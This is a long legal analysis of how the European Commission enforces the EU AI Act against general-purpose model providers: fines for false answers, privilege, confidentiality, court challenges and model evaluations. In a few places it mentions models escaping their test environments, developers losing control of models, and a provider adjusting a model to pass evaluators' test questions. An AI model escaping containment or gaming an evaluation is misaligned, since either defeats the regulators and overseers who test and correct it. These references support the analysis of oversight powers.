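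General Electric notified its purchase of LM Wind Power, a maker of wind turbine blades, on 11 January 2017. In the notification form, it stated that it was not developing any offshore turbine more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt model. But the previous December it had written to potential customers offering a 12-megawatt turbine. On 20 January, one customer told the Commission that it found General Electric's plans convincing. The Commission then asked for documents and received more than 350, which showed that General Electric had been making progress on the new turbine for months. General Electric withdrew the notification and filed a corrected one, and the Commission approved the purchase in March without conditions. Two years later, the Commission fined the company €52 million.

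The Sigma-Aldrich case concerned Merck's 2015 takeover of the company. To win approval, the companies proposed to sell part of Sigma-Aldrich's business. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Nothing but the truth*, Sigma-Aldrich did not mention its innovation project iCap, which was closely linked to that part of the business, in its submissions on the sale or in its replies to two information requests. The Commission found three infringements and fined Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million in May 2021, a figure confirmed in its press release on the decision, *Mergers*. It had also brought charges against Merck but dropped them after hearings in 2020.

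Both requests in the Sigma-Aldrich case were simple requests, so the Commission has already fined a company for false answers to such requests. In an opinion, the member states' advisory committee dates them to 29 May and 2 June 2015 and places them under Article 11(2) of the Merger Regulation, which governs simple requests (European Commission, 2021).

In the Facebook and General Electric cases, the false information did not change the outcome. The Commission had also assessed the WhatsApp takeover on the assumption that Facebook could match the two services' accounts, and it would have approved General Electric's purchase anyway. It fined both companies because it cannot assess a takeover without accurate facts. An AI provider will likewise probably not escape a fine by showing that its security met Article 55 and that its false description of that security made no difference.

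### When a mistake is negligent

A company acts intentionally if it sends an answer that it knows is wrong or accepts may be wrong. It acts negligently if it does not know the answer is wrong but would have known with reasonable care.

The Commission has seldom needed to prove intent. It described Facebook's conduct as "at least negligent" and Sigma-Aldrich's as deliberate or at least negligent. It accused General Electric of acting "intentionally or at least negligently", but found only negligence in the final decision.

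General Electric argued that its errors were inadvertent. The European Commission rejected this for several reasons that would be easy to apply to an AI company:

- The questions about future products were standard ones, and General Electric had notified many mergers before.
- It had described its competitors' future turbines in detail, so it clearly understood what the Commission was asking.
- The Commission had asked about the company's development plans repeatedly and explained why they mattered.
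- The company's representative had signed a declaration that the information was correct, which also mentioned the possibility of fines.

An AI provider has a somewhat better defence on the first of these points, at least for now, because the August questions were new to everyone and some terms, such as "external evaluation", have no settled meaning. But that defence will weaken with each round of requests, and the warning about fines in an Article 91 letter serves much the same purpose as the declaration in a merger form.

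General Electric also argued that the Commission should have asked further questions if it was in doubt. The Commission replied that the company had a duty to give correct information from the start. It also gave the company no credit for using outside lawyers, citing the Merger Regulation's counterpart to Article 91(5) of the AI Act, which makes clients responsible for their lawyers' answers.

The Facebook case suggests that what employees know can count against the company. This is a risk for a laboratory with thousands of staff. The lawyer who drafts the answer may believe that only a few people can copy the model's weights, when any engineer on the infrastructure team could have corrected the mistake. The Commission would probably consider it negligent not to ask that team.

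A provider can give a wrong answer without being negligent. Suppose a provider buys a dataset, asks the supplier in writing whether it respected rightholders' reservations, checks a sample and finds nothing wrong. If the supplier lied, the provider's answer to the AI Office may be incorrect, but the provider took reasonable care and the Commission should not be able to fine it.

### How the Commission arrives at an amount

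Under Article 101, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, taking account of proportionality and appropriateness. It must also consider any commitments the provider made under Article 93(3) or in a code of practice. The Merger Regulation also refers to nature, gravity and duration, so the merger decisions give some idea of how the Commission might apply these factors.

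Duration had little effect on the fine in the General Electric case. In the Commission's view, a company commits this kind of infringement when it submits the false information, so the fine does not increase the longer the error goes uncorrected. By the same reasoning, a later correction does not undo the infringement. General Electric filed a corrected form within five weeks but received no reduction for it.

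Correcting a wrong answer can still help. The Commission emphasised that it had learned the truth from a customer and that General Electric had never volunteered it. A provider that finds and reports its own mistake before anyone else does would be in a different position. Employees and business customers can also report a company through the AI Office's own channels, so a false answer may not stay hidden for long.

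Facebook received a reduction because it admitted the infringement and waived its rights to see the Commission's file and to have an oral hearing. General Electric admitted that its form was inaccurate in some respects, but it declined a similar arrangement and contested the case. Article 101 does not list cooperation as a factor, though the Commission could consider it when assessing proportionality.

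General Electric's turnover in 2018 was €102.976 billion, so the maximum fine under the merger rules, 1% of turnover, was about €1.03 billion. The Commission fined it €52 million, about 5% of that maximum and 0.05% of turnover. In setting the fine, the Commission took into account the value of the purchase and the small share of the group's turnover from the business concerned. A large technology group could likewise argue for a lower fine if its AI models brought in only a small part of its income.

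A provider with a turnover of €20 billion would be fined about €10 million at 0.05% of turnover, or about €30 million at 5% of the Article 101 ceiling. Neither figure is a prediction of what the Commission would do. Facebook paid more than twice as much as General Electric despite a much smaller turnover, and the Commission did not use a published formula in either case.

Some of the reasoning in the merger cases applies only to mergers, which the Commission must decide on within tight legal deadlines, so it depends heavily on the companies' first answers. It has no such deadline when it checks a provider's compliance with the AI Act, so it could discover an error and ask again. But it also told General Electric that companies often hold the only information about their secret development projects. This applies at least as well to AI laboratories, since few outsiders can check how a laboratory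 trained a model or what happened during an internal test.

### The same ceiling as for a breach of the main duties

The ceiling of 3% or €15 million also applies when a provider breaches its substantive duties, for example by failing to assess systemic risks or to protect a model against theft. EU laws usually treat a false answer as a less serious offence. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its turnover for breaching its main duties, but only up to 1% for supplying false information.

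The AI Act itself draws the same distinction for AI systems. Under Article 99(5), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*, a company that gives false information to a national authority, or to a body that certifies AI systems, faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide from October 2024, already showed this ceiling in the same chart as the different one in Article 101.

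The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sharpened the contrast by adding Article 75c to the Act and leaving Article 101 unchanged. The new article applies the lower ceiling in Article 99(5) to false answers about AI systems that the AI Office supervises itself, such as a chatbot built on its provider's own model.

Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion sells a chatbot based on its own model and makes the same false statement about a safety filter in two replies to the AI Office. It could be fined up to €200 million for the statement in the reply about the chatbot and up to €600 million for the one in the reply about the model.

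The gap can be wider for smaller companies. Article 99(5) now caps fines for "small mid-caps" (firms that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise) at the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore risks at most €1 million for a false answer about an AI system. Article 101 has no similar rule, so a false answer about a model could cost the same firm up to €15 million.

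A provider could argue that the 3% ceiling in Article 101 is disproportionate. A wrong number in a questionnaire does less harm than leaving a dangerous model unprotected. The legislators set the ceiling for the same conduct at 1% almost everywhere else, including in 2026 for the same regulator. Nothing in the structure of the Act explains why the ceiling should be three times as high when the lie is about a model rather than the product built on it.

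The Commission does not have to fine up to the ceiling. It must set a proportionate amount in each case, and a company can ask the Court of Justice to reduce it. There is also a reason to punish false answers severely, because a provider may lie to hide a breach of its main duties. Some managers would take that risk if the fine for lying could be much lower than the fine for the breach. But this argument has limits, because a company caught lying could also be fined for the hidden breach. The Digital Services Act also faces the same problem, yet its ceiling is only 1%.

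A challenge to the ceiling on fines would probably fail, because EU courts give the legislators wide discretion over penalties. The comparison with the Digital Services Act is more useful to a company disputing the amount of a particular fine. If the Commission fined a provider 2% of its turnover for one careless answer, it would have to explain why the answer deserved twice the maximum under that Act.

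Under its procedural regulation, the European Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

### Whether the Commission can impose daily penalties

When an answer is incomplete, the regulator mainly wants the missing information. A periodic penalty payment is therefore often more useful than a fine, because it grows with each day of delay.

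Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments only in its rules on setting the amount, and does not give the Commission the power to impose them. The Act also does not specify when such payments against a model provider would begin, how high they could be or what the Commission could use them to make the provider do. Article 101's paragraph on court review mentions only fines.

One could argue that the Commission has the power to impose periodic penalty payments, because the legislators must have had a reason to mention them. The procedural regulation also mentions them, in its rules on how long the Commission has to impose and collect penalties, but it cannot create a penalty that the Act does not contain.

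The argument against is much stronger. EU law requires a clear legal basis for any penalty, and a passing reference without a maximum amount hardly provides one. The legislators also created the power explicitly in the new rules for AI systems. Those rules, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c*, list seven purposes for which the AI Office may impose periodic payments, including making a company comply with an information request ordered by decision. The payments run from a date set in the decision and are capped at 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion. The legislators could have added the same paragraph to Article 101 at the same time, but they did not do so.

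The Commission has so far prepared detailed rules for the two regimes separately. On 12 October it opened a consultation on draft rules for cases about AI systems under Article 75c, and it planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

A company that supplies both a model and a product built on it may therefore face daily payments for questions about the product but not for questions about the model. If it gives an incomplete answer about the model, the AI Office can fine it or ask again. If the missing facts also concern the product, such as how a chatbot's safety filter works, the AI Office could use the rules for AI systems to order the company to supply them and add a payment for each day of delay. Article 75a allows the AI Office to use this information only for the purposes of the AI Act, but those purposes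 appear to include checking the model. A laboratory that sells only access to its model would not face these daily payments.

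## What a provider may withhold, keep confidential or challenge in court

Article 91 of the AI Act contains no exceptions for sensitive questions, but a provider does not have to give the AI Office everything it requests. The provider may refuse to admit an infringement and may withhold some legal advice. The EU courts developed both rights in competition cases as part of the rights of the defence, a general principle of EU law. Both should therefore apply under the AI Act, although no court has yet decided this. Business secrets are treated as confidential, but they are not grounds for refusing to answer. Whether a provider can challenge a request in court depends on whether it is binding, and it is unsettled whether the August letters are.

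### Questions that ask for a confession

In competition investigations, the Commission may compel a company to supply the facts it knows and the documents it holds, even if they help to prove an infringement, but it may not compel answers that might involve admitting the infringement, because the Commission has to prove that itself (European Court of Justice, 1989). The Court set out this reasoning on 18 October 1989 in both Orkem (374/87) and Solvay (27/88), cases brought by chemical companies that the Commission had ordered to answer questions about suspected breaches of competition law.

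In one question, the Commission asked Orkem for details of "every step or concerted measure" that may have supported certain price initiatives, according to the case note *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)*. Orkem could hardly have answered without admitting that it had taken part in price-fixing. In Solvay's case, the Court annulled three questions and left the rest of the decision in force, so a company that succeeds with this argument still has to answer the other questions.

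In Mannesmannröhren-Werke (T-112/98), the General Court later refused to recognise an absolute right to silence, according to the summary on BAILII, an online database of judgments.

Under the AI Act, a provider must supply existing documents that the AI Office requests, such as security test results, even if they show that its protection was poor. It may decline to answer a question that assumes a breach, such as "Why did you break Article 55?" The AI Office can usually get the same facts by asking factual questions instead, such as what protection the model had on the day of a break-in and who had approved it.

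The line is harder to draw here than in a cartel case, because some duties under the Act consist only of having a document. If the AI Office asks whether a company has a copyright policy, answering "no" comes close to admitting a breach of Article 53. A court would probably still require an answer, because the question concerns only a fact, and the Commission must show that the duty applied and that the company acted intentionally or negligently before it can impose a fine. If companies could refuse to answer, the AI Office could not check the Act's simplest duties by asking about them.

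The right against self-incrimination protects a company only when it is compelled to answer. In Dalmine (2004), a judgment reproduced by Lexploria, the court linked the right to requests that a company must answer or face a penalty. The right should therefore apply in full if a provider can be fined for not answering. If a provider cannot be fined for ignoring a "simple request", it does not need the right because it can leave the question unanswered, but it will struggle to keep the Commission from using any admission it volunteers.

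A provider can decline to answer a question if doing so would mean admitting an infringement. It should identify the question and explain why it is not answering, since a reply that leaves out a question without explanation may count as incomplete.

### Legal advice

In 1982, the Court of Justice held in AM & S (155/79) that the Commission may not demand a company's written communications with an independent lawyer if they relate to the company's defence. The lawyer must be entitled to practise in a member state or, now, in another country of the European Economic Area. In Akzo Nobel (C-550/07 P), in 2010, the Court refused to extend this protection, known as legal professional privilege, to in-house lawyers. It reasoned that an employee is less independent of the company than an outside lawyer, even if both belong to the same bar.

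American companies are used to broader protection, because US law also covers advice from their own legal departments. The chipmaker Broadcom is now challenging the narrower EU protection in court. It bought the software company VMware in 2023 and changed its business model, which led to complaints to the Commission, according to the US law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). In February 2026 the Commission ordered Broadcom to produce documents within five weeks, including some that are privileged in the United States.

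Broadcom objected, and the Commission agreed to exempt advice from all outside lawyers, wherever they had qualified. It called this an exceptional step, based on respect for other countries' legal systems. Macfarlanes, a British law firm, notes that Broadcom still had to produce communications with its in-house lawyers. Broadcom asked the General Court to suspend that part of the order. The court's president refused on 3 August, according to Blake Morgan's *The importance of obtaining legal advice from external counsel*.

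An American AI laboratory whose model had escaped its test environment might hold three memos, each by a different lawyer, on whether it had to report the incident. The table applies the case law to each memo.

| Author of the memo | Privileged under EU case law | Treatment in the Broadcom request |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels law firm, with lawyers admitted in Belgium | Yes | Exempt |
| New York law firm, with lawyers admitted only in the US | No | Exempt by concession |
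| The company's general counsel in San Francisco | No | Company had to produce it |

The laboratory could not count on the same concession for the New York memo, because the Commission limited it to Broadcom's case and to that stage of the investigation. Keeping the memos in California would not help either. The General Court found that a request may cover documents stored outside the EU, since Commission officials do not have to act abroad to obtain them. It also noted that companies could otherwise obstruct investigations by moving their data out of the EU.

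Its further claim that a parent company has the same obligations as the subsidiary that receives the request may not apply under the AI Act, because the claim rests on competition law's broad concept of an "undertaking", whereas Article 91 refers only to the provider.

The Broadcom ruling is provisional. The action for annulment is still pending, and Broadcom has appealed against the refusal to suspend the order. The Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents more than 48,000 in-house lawyers, is seeking to intervene. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *GCs to defend legal privilege before CJEU* (2026), it argues that the number of member states recognising in-house privilege has more than doubled in 15 years. This is relevant because in Akzo Nobel the Court relied partly on the absence of a clear trend in national laws.

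The August letters are titled "simple request", which creates a separate problem for US companies. If a company voluntarily gives privileged advice to a foreign regulator, an American court may decide that it has waived the privilege, and its opponents in US lawsuits can then demand the advice. According to Blake Morgan, the Commission generally uses binding decisions in competition cases so that a reply does not count as voluntary. A company that answers a simple request has a weaker argument that it was compelled to reply. A US provider would therefore have good reason to ask the AI Office for a request by decision before handing over advice from its in-house lawyers.

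### Trade secrets and source code

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, and everyone else involved in applying the Act, to keep the information they obtain confidential. The text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, mentions trade secrets and source code. Authorities must protect the information with adequate cybersecurity and delete it as soon as they no longer need it. The Commission may share it with regulators outside the EU only where necessary and under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

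These confidentiality duties govern how the Commission handles information after receiving it. They do not entitle a provider to withhold information, and the reference to source code would be pointless if companies could always keep their code from the authorities. The aim, according to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, is "trustful and constructive cooperation". A provider that refuses to describe its security measures because they are secret has therefore failed to comply with the request.

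Under Article 78(2), authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk posed by AI systems and exercising their powers. This is stricter than the "necessary" in Article 91, and a provider could cite it against a request for, say, the names of every engineer with access to a model. However, the limit may not cover requests about models, since the paragraph refers to the risk posed by AI systems.

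Commentators disagree about whom Article 78 favours. A 2025 post on Oxford Law Blogs argued that it lets companies obstruct regulators, who must meet a high threshold while a company often only has to assert that something is secret. The criticism is fair of Article 78 itself, which does not require a company to justify its claims. But the procedural regulation the Commission adopted a year later largely fills that gap for model providers.

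Under Article 9 of the European Commission's procedural regulation, the Commission may ask a provider to identify the business secrets in its documents. It can then set a time limit for the provider to:

- justify each claim, document by document;
- supply a version in which it has clearly blacked out the secrets; and
- briefly describe each deleted passage without revealing its content.

A company reporting on how it protects its models, for example, might black out the layout of its data centre and write "location of security equipment" beside the redaction. If it blacked out the whole report, it would have to justify redacting each paragraph.

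If a provider does not follow the Commission's instructions on marking confidential information in time, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. This rule applies only when the provider ignores those instructions, so a provider does not lose confidentiality under it by sending an unmarked document before the Commission has asked for any marking.

If the Commission rejects a claim, or considers that an overriding interest requires disclosure, it must tell the provider, which has one week to object. The Commission can then issue a reasoned decision and must wait at least another week before disclosing the information. The provider can use that time to ask the General Court to suspend the decision.

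The Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Samenwerkende Elektriciteits-Produktiebedrijven (SEP) NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1994). SEP, a Dutch electricity company, did not want to give the Commission a gas contract because national officials might see it. The Court upheld the demand but held that the Commission must decide on such an objection before passing the document on, so that the company can go to court first. An AI company worried about leaks would probably also have to supply the information, but could challenge a decision to pass it on.

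Article 9 may not apply before formal proceedings open. Its first two paragraphs, which prohibit disclosure and require the Commission to warn companies that others may see their documents, cover only information obtained for proceedings already opened. The paragraph on marking refers more broadly to "documents in its file". The Commission can plausibly use that paragraph earlier, since it has a file as soon as it starts collecting answers. However, the preamble describes the power as covering documents submitted "in the course of proceedings".

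Article 78 protects earlier answers despite the gap, because it applies from the moment the Commission receives them. It is still sensible for a provider to mark its secrets when it replies to the first request, so that it does not have to identify them years later at short notice. It should also state that it is replying to a request under Article 91, because the title "simple request" could lead someone to argue that the reply was voluntary. Under Article 9(2), companies that voluntarily supply documents for opened proceedings agree that the Commission may give others access to them under its rules.

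### Whether the Commission must hear a provider before it asks

Article 94 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives providers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the EU's general law on market surveillance. Those rights apply with the necessary changes, and more specific rights in the AI Act take priority.

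Article 18 was written for national authorities that take action against products, for example by ordering a recall. Before taking any "measure, decision or order", the authority must give the company at least 10 working days to comment, unless the matter is too urgent to wait. It must also state the exact grounds for its decision and tell the company how, and by when, it can challenge it.

If an information request is a "measure", the Commission had to consult more than 30 companies before sending the August letters. To send the letters on 24 August, it would have had to write to the companies by about 7 August, five days after its powers began. There are no reports that it did.

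A provider probably has no right to a hearing before it receives an ordinary request. The word "measure" is broad enough to include a request, but Article 101 lists failing to comply with a "request" under Article 91 separately from failing to comply with a "measure" under Article 93, which covers steps such as restricting a model. Article 91 also makes prior talks optional, which would be odd if Article 94 made a hearing compulsory. A hearing would add little anyway, since the request is itself an invitation to provide information.

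The argument is stronger for a second request made by decision, because Article 18 expressly mentions decisions. If Article 18 applies, the Commission would have to tell the provider that it can go to court, which Article 91 does not require. The Commission could easily avoid the dispute by sending the provider a draft and allowing 10 working days for comments.

### When a provider can go to court

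In December 1980 the Commission told IBM that it had opened a competition case against it and set out its objections. IBM asked the European Court of Justice to annul both steps, but the Court refused to examine the complaint (*Judgment of the Court, IBM/Commission, Case 60/81*, 1981).

In IBM's case against the Commission, the Court held that a company can seek annulment only of an act whose binding legal effects clearly change its legal position. In a procedure with several stages, this is normally the final decision. A company that thinks an earlier step was unlawful can object to it when challenging that decision. The Commission's letter did not meet this test, even though it forced IBM to prepare a defence and restarted the time limit for imposing a fine. The Court left open whether it might step in earlier if an act lacked "even the appearance of legality".

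A binding order to supply information passes this test, because the company has to answer or pay a penalty. The French companies Vivendi and Lagardère were able to challenge such orders, which covered WhatsApp and other messages on personal devices that staff had used for business. The orders were suspended in interim proceedings until the main cases ended, and the General Court dismissed both challenges on 3 June 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *EU General Court upholds European Commission sweeping demand for messages in Vivendi* (2026). The companies still gained a delay of more than two years. Broadcom gained less time, because the court suspended the order against Broadcom in May but lifted the suspension in August.

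Whether a provider can challenge the August letters in court depends on their substance rather than their title, because the Court held in IBM's case that the form of an act is in principle irrelevant. If the Commission can fine a provider for ignoring a letter, that letter is probably binding and open to challenge. If only a second request can lead to such a fine, the letter is a preparatory step and the General Court would reject an action against it as inadmissible.

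A provider that wants the letter annulled has to argue that it was obliged to answer, which a provider that stayed silent would not want to establish. The Commission could defeat the action by arguing that the letter was not binding, but would then find it very hard to fine anyone for ignoring the letter.

No challenge to the 2026 requests appears to have become public by early December. An action for annulment must normally reach the General Court within two months of notification, plus 10 days for distance. For a letter received on 24 August, that period ended on 3 November. The court publishes notices of new cases with some delay, so a case filed near the deadline might not be visible yet. A provider that let the period pass can still contest the questions in a later case about a fine if the letter was only preparatory, but if the letter was binding, the Commission could argue that the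 provider is too late.

A provider's right to go to court is firmest once the Commission has fined it. Under Article 101(5), the Court of Justice has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, which means that it can cancel, reduce or increase them. A provider that appeals against a small fine therefore risks a larger one.

The challenge to the first fine under the Digital Services Act shows how a company might use this stage. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million. Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA* reported that X, its owner Elon Musk and xAI Holdings each brought a case on 16 February 2026. According to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), the official notice of the xAI case, the company asks the General Court to annul the whole decision, or failing that the part addressed to xAI, or failing that all or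 part of the fines. An AI provider could challenge a fine in the same way and add its objections to the original information request.

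## How a request can lead to a formal case and a fine

A request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act neither accuses the provider nor opens formal proceedings. In early December 2026, when the press was already writing about investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information", as Stanciuc reported. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send preliminary findings and let the provider reply.

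The Commission can later open a case over the conduct it asked about, such as weak protection of a model, or over a false or incomplete answer.

The Commission's procedural regulation contains most of the steps between a request and a fine. The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. It planned to adopt the final text by the end of June but did not do so until 20 July, so the rules took effect eight days after the enforcement powers.

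### What the Commission can do without opening proceedings

Under Article 5(2) of the procedural regulation, the Commission may use all its powers over model providers before it opens proceedings. The table lists the conditions in Articles 91 to 93 of the Act.

| Step | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Ask for additional information (Article 91) | The information is necessary to assess compliance |
| Evaluate a model to check compliance (Article 92) | The answers to earlier requests are insufficient |
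| Evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk (Article 92) | The model carries systemic risk |
| Request compliance with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Request measures to reduce a risk (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern |
| Request restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate |

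The AI Office's simplest next step is to ask again. The Act does not limit the number of requests, and a follow-up can be much narrower than the original. Article 91 does not require the AI Office to tell a provider that its answer was satisfactory, so a provider that hears nothing for a year cannot assume that the matter is over.

### Evaluating a model

In an evaluation under Article 92, the AI Office or experts it appoints examine the model themselves. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board but does not need the Board's consent.

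Article 92 does not define when information is "insufficient". A refusal to answer or a vague reply clearly qualifies. A detailed answer may also be insufficient if the AI Office cannot check it from documents alone. For example, if a company writes that its safety filter stops nearly all requests for help with cyberattacks, the AI Office can only confirm this by sending the model such requests.

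The AI Office can skip this condition when it investigates systemic risk. Article 92 mentions one likely trigger, a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. The European Commission said the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, but there are no reports that the panel issued an alert. Constantin reported that Virkkunen told the panel the AI Office's questions on security included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Evaluators could test whether models can break out.

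Article 2 of the European Commission's procedural regulation allows access to a model's weights, source code and host computers, as well as access through an ordinary programming interface. Evaluators may also inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The decision requesting access can set a minimum speed and capacity, because an evaluation may involve many thousands of prompts and a provider could otherwise slow it down by limiting the connection.

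The draft also mentioned all levels of access that a provider gives its own employees. PPC Land reported that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that this standard would vary from company to company and pointed out that a provider had no way to contest the terms before complying. The association asked instead for access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". The Commission did not adopt this wording. The final text keeps the reference to employees and adds that access is "not limited to" their level, but requires it to be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. The text contains no procedure for contesting the terms, so a provider that objects would have to ask the General Court to suspend the decision.

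The Commission may also require a provider to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do. A company that could read the test questions might adjust the model to pass them. But without logs, the company has less evidence if something goes wrong, such as someone copying the weights during the evaluation. The draft would have let the Commission require providers to "disable and remove" logging, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The final version mentions only disabling it, so a provider can keep its logging tools and turn them back on afterwards.

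When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts between them and AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This could narrow the choice, since many people who have tested advanced models have worked with the companies that make them. A provider can object that an expert lacks independence or qualifications, but the Commission may end the appointment on that ground only if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove it.

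A provider that refuses access risks the same maximum fine as one that gives a false answer. Evaluations carry this risk, unlike the arrangements that existed before August. In May, Regnier said that once its powers began, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed" access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. ENISA's tests in September relied on the companies' permission, so they were not evaluations under Article 92.

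It is less clear whether the Commission can evaluate a model before release. Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can. Article 92 does not mention release, but a provider could object, as it would to an information request, that Article 2(8) excludes testing before a model reaches the market.

### Requesting measures

Article 93 of the AI Act lists the measures the Commission may request. A provider that does not comply risks a fine under Article 101, so these requests are binding in practice.

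The Commission can ask a company with no copyright policy or EU representative to fix this, because Article 93(1)(a) covers the duties in Articles 53 and 54, but it does not cover the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. If the AI Office learned from OpenAI's or Anthropic's answers that their test environments were too easy to escape, it would apparently have to evaluate a model before it could require better containment. A recital reproduced by Springlex, an online collection of EU law, refers more loosely to "identified systemic risks", but a recital cannot override the article.

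The Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The article attaches fewer conditions to these steps than to requests for risk mitigation, and does not require an evaluation first. The general principle of proportionality partly makes up for this, because a court would expect the Commission to explain why a milder measure was not enough. That would be difficult if nobody had tested the model.

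The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also takes back or disables what customers already have. The difference is small for a model that runs on the provider's own servers, since the provider can switch off access for everyone in the EU. A provider that has published its model's weights can stop offering the download, but it cannot retrieve the copies on other people's computers.

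Because these are clearly "measures", the provider should normally have 10 working days under Article 94 to comment, unless the case is urgent.

A provider can sometimes avoid a measure by offering commitments. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue, in which the provider of a model with systemic risk may propose its own ways to reduce the risk. For instance, it might commit to running its hacking tests only on computers without an internet connection. The Commission can make this commitment binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Providers whose models carry no systemic risk do not have this option, and neither does a provider whose only problem is a missing training-data summary.

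The Act does not list breaking a commitment as a separate ground for a fine. The Commission could reopen a closed case and pursue the original breach, or treat the commitment as a measure under Article 93. A court might not accept the second approach, because the provider offered the commitment and the Commission did not request it.

### Interim measures

Article 5(3) of the procedural regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. This requires an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act covers, and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence so far points to a breach. The draft already contained this power, as CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) noted in March.

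The AI Act's articles on supervising model providers do not mention interim measures. The legal basis of the procedural regulation covers only evaluations and fine proceedings, and an order that takes a product off the market before proceedings begin is hard to describe as either. When EU legislators wanted the Commission to have interim measures, they wrote them into the law, as in Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003 on competition and Article 70 of the Digital Services Act. Article 5(3) of the procedural regulation closely resembles those provisions.

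In Camera Care (792/79 R), in 1980, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation then in force did not mention them. The Court reasoned that the power to end an infringement would be ineffective if the damage were already done by the time of the final decision. The Commission could cite this precedent and argue that the same applies to its power under Article 93 to restrict or withdraw a model.

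This argument helps the Commission, but mainly because of Article 93. If the Commission can already request a restriction where "necessary and appropriate", and can skip the usual hearing in urgent cases, it hardly needs Article 5(3). An order based only on Article 5(3) would also be difficult to enforce, because Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a measure under Article 93 but does not mention interim measures. The Commission would therefore be much safer citing Article 93 in any urgent order.

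Article 5(3) also sets no limit on how long an interim measure can last, and it applies only before proceedings open. After that, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93 anyway.

### Opening proceedings and sending preliminary findings

The procedural regulation sets no threshold of evidence for opening proceedings, and the Commission can open them without first hearing the provider or sending an information request. A complaint from a company that builds on the model can also lead to a case. Opening a case does not mean the Commission has found that the provider broke the law.

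If the Commission still intends to impose a fine after investigating, it must set out its case in preliminary findings. It then gives the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing, up from 14 in the draft.

The reply can be up to 50 pages long, with at most 4,700 characters per page, or about 235,000 characters in total. Annexes do not count towards this limit if they contain only evidence and are of a proportionate length. The reply must be in an official EU language, and supporting documents in any other language, such as Chinese engineering records, must come with a translation into one. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. Unlike the rules for EU competition cases, the regulation does not provide for an oral hearing, so the written reply may be the provider's only real opportunity to defend itself.

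The extra week matters because the provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. Suppose the Commission sends them on Monday 1 March 2027 with the minimum period for a reply, and the provider's outside lawyers get access to the file on 8 March. The lawyers have until 15 March to ask for versions of further documents that they can show their client. The reply would have been due that same day under the draft's 14 days, but the final rules make it due on 22 March. That is still tight for a case about how a model behaved. The Commission can set a longer period or grant an extension, and in a technical case it would probably have to, because it must take account of the right to be heard.

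### Who can see the file

On request, the provider receives every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with other companies' business secrets blacked out. A small group of named lawyers, economists and technical experts, none of whom may be employees of the provider, can normally see all the documents on the file without redactions. They may not pass on what they read, even to the provider.

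In a case about security, for instance, the file might contain a rival laboratory's answer to the August questions, describing how it isolates models during tests. If the Commission argued that the provider's isolation was worse than the industry standard, the provider's lawyers could check the comparison, but its engineers, who would probably understand it best, could not. The outside experts can ask the Commission to provide a redacted version or admit more outside advisers, but only if this is "indispensable" for the defence.

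The experts also have to tell the Commission if they take a job with the provider, or with another company in the same markets, during the investigation or in the three years after it ends. Some may be reluctant to accept this, because people in the field often move between laboratories and outside testing organisations.

In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold or partly black out a document, even from the outside team, if disclosure would do more harm than good. The team also has no access to internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel. If an alert from the panel started the case, the provider may therefore never see the experts' internal discussions about it. However, the Commission may disclose and use whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

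### Decision, closure and reopening

After considering the reply, the Commission can fine the provider, which may challenge the decision in court. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must issue a decision closing the proceedings. If the case began with a complaint from a company that uses the model, the Commission must first let that company comment. The procedural regulation sets no deadline for either decision.

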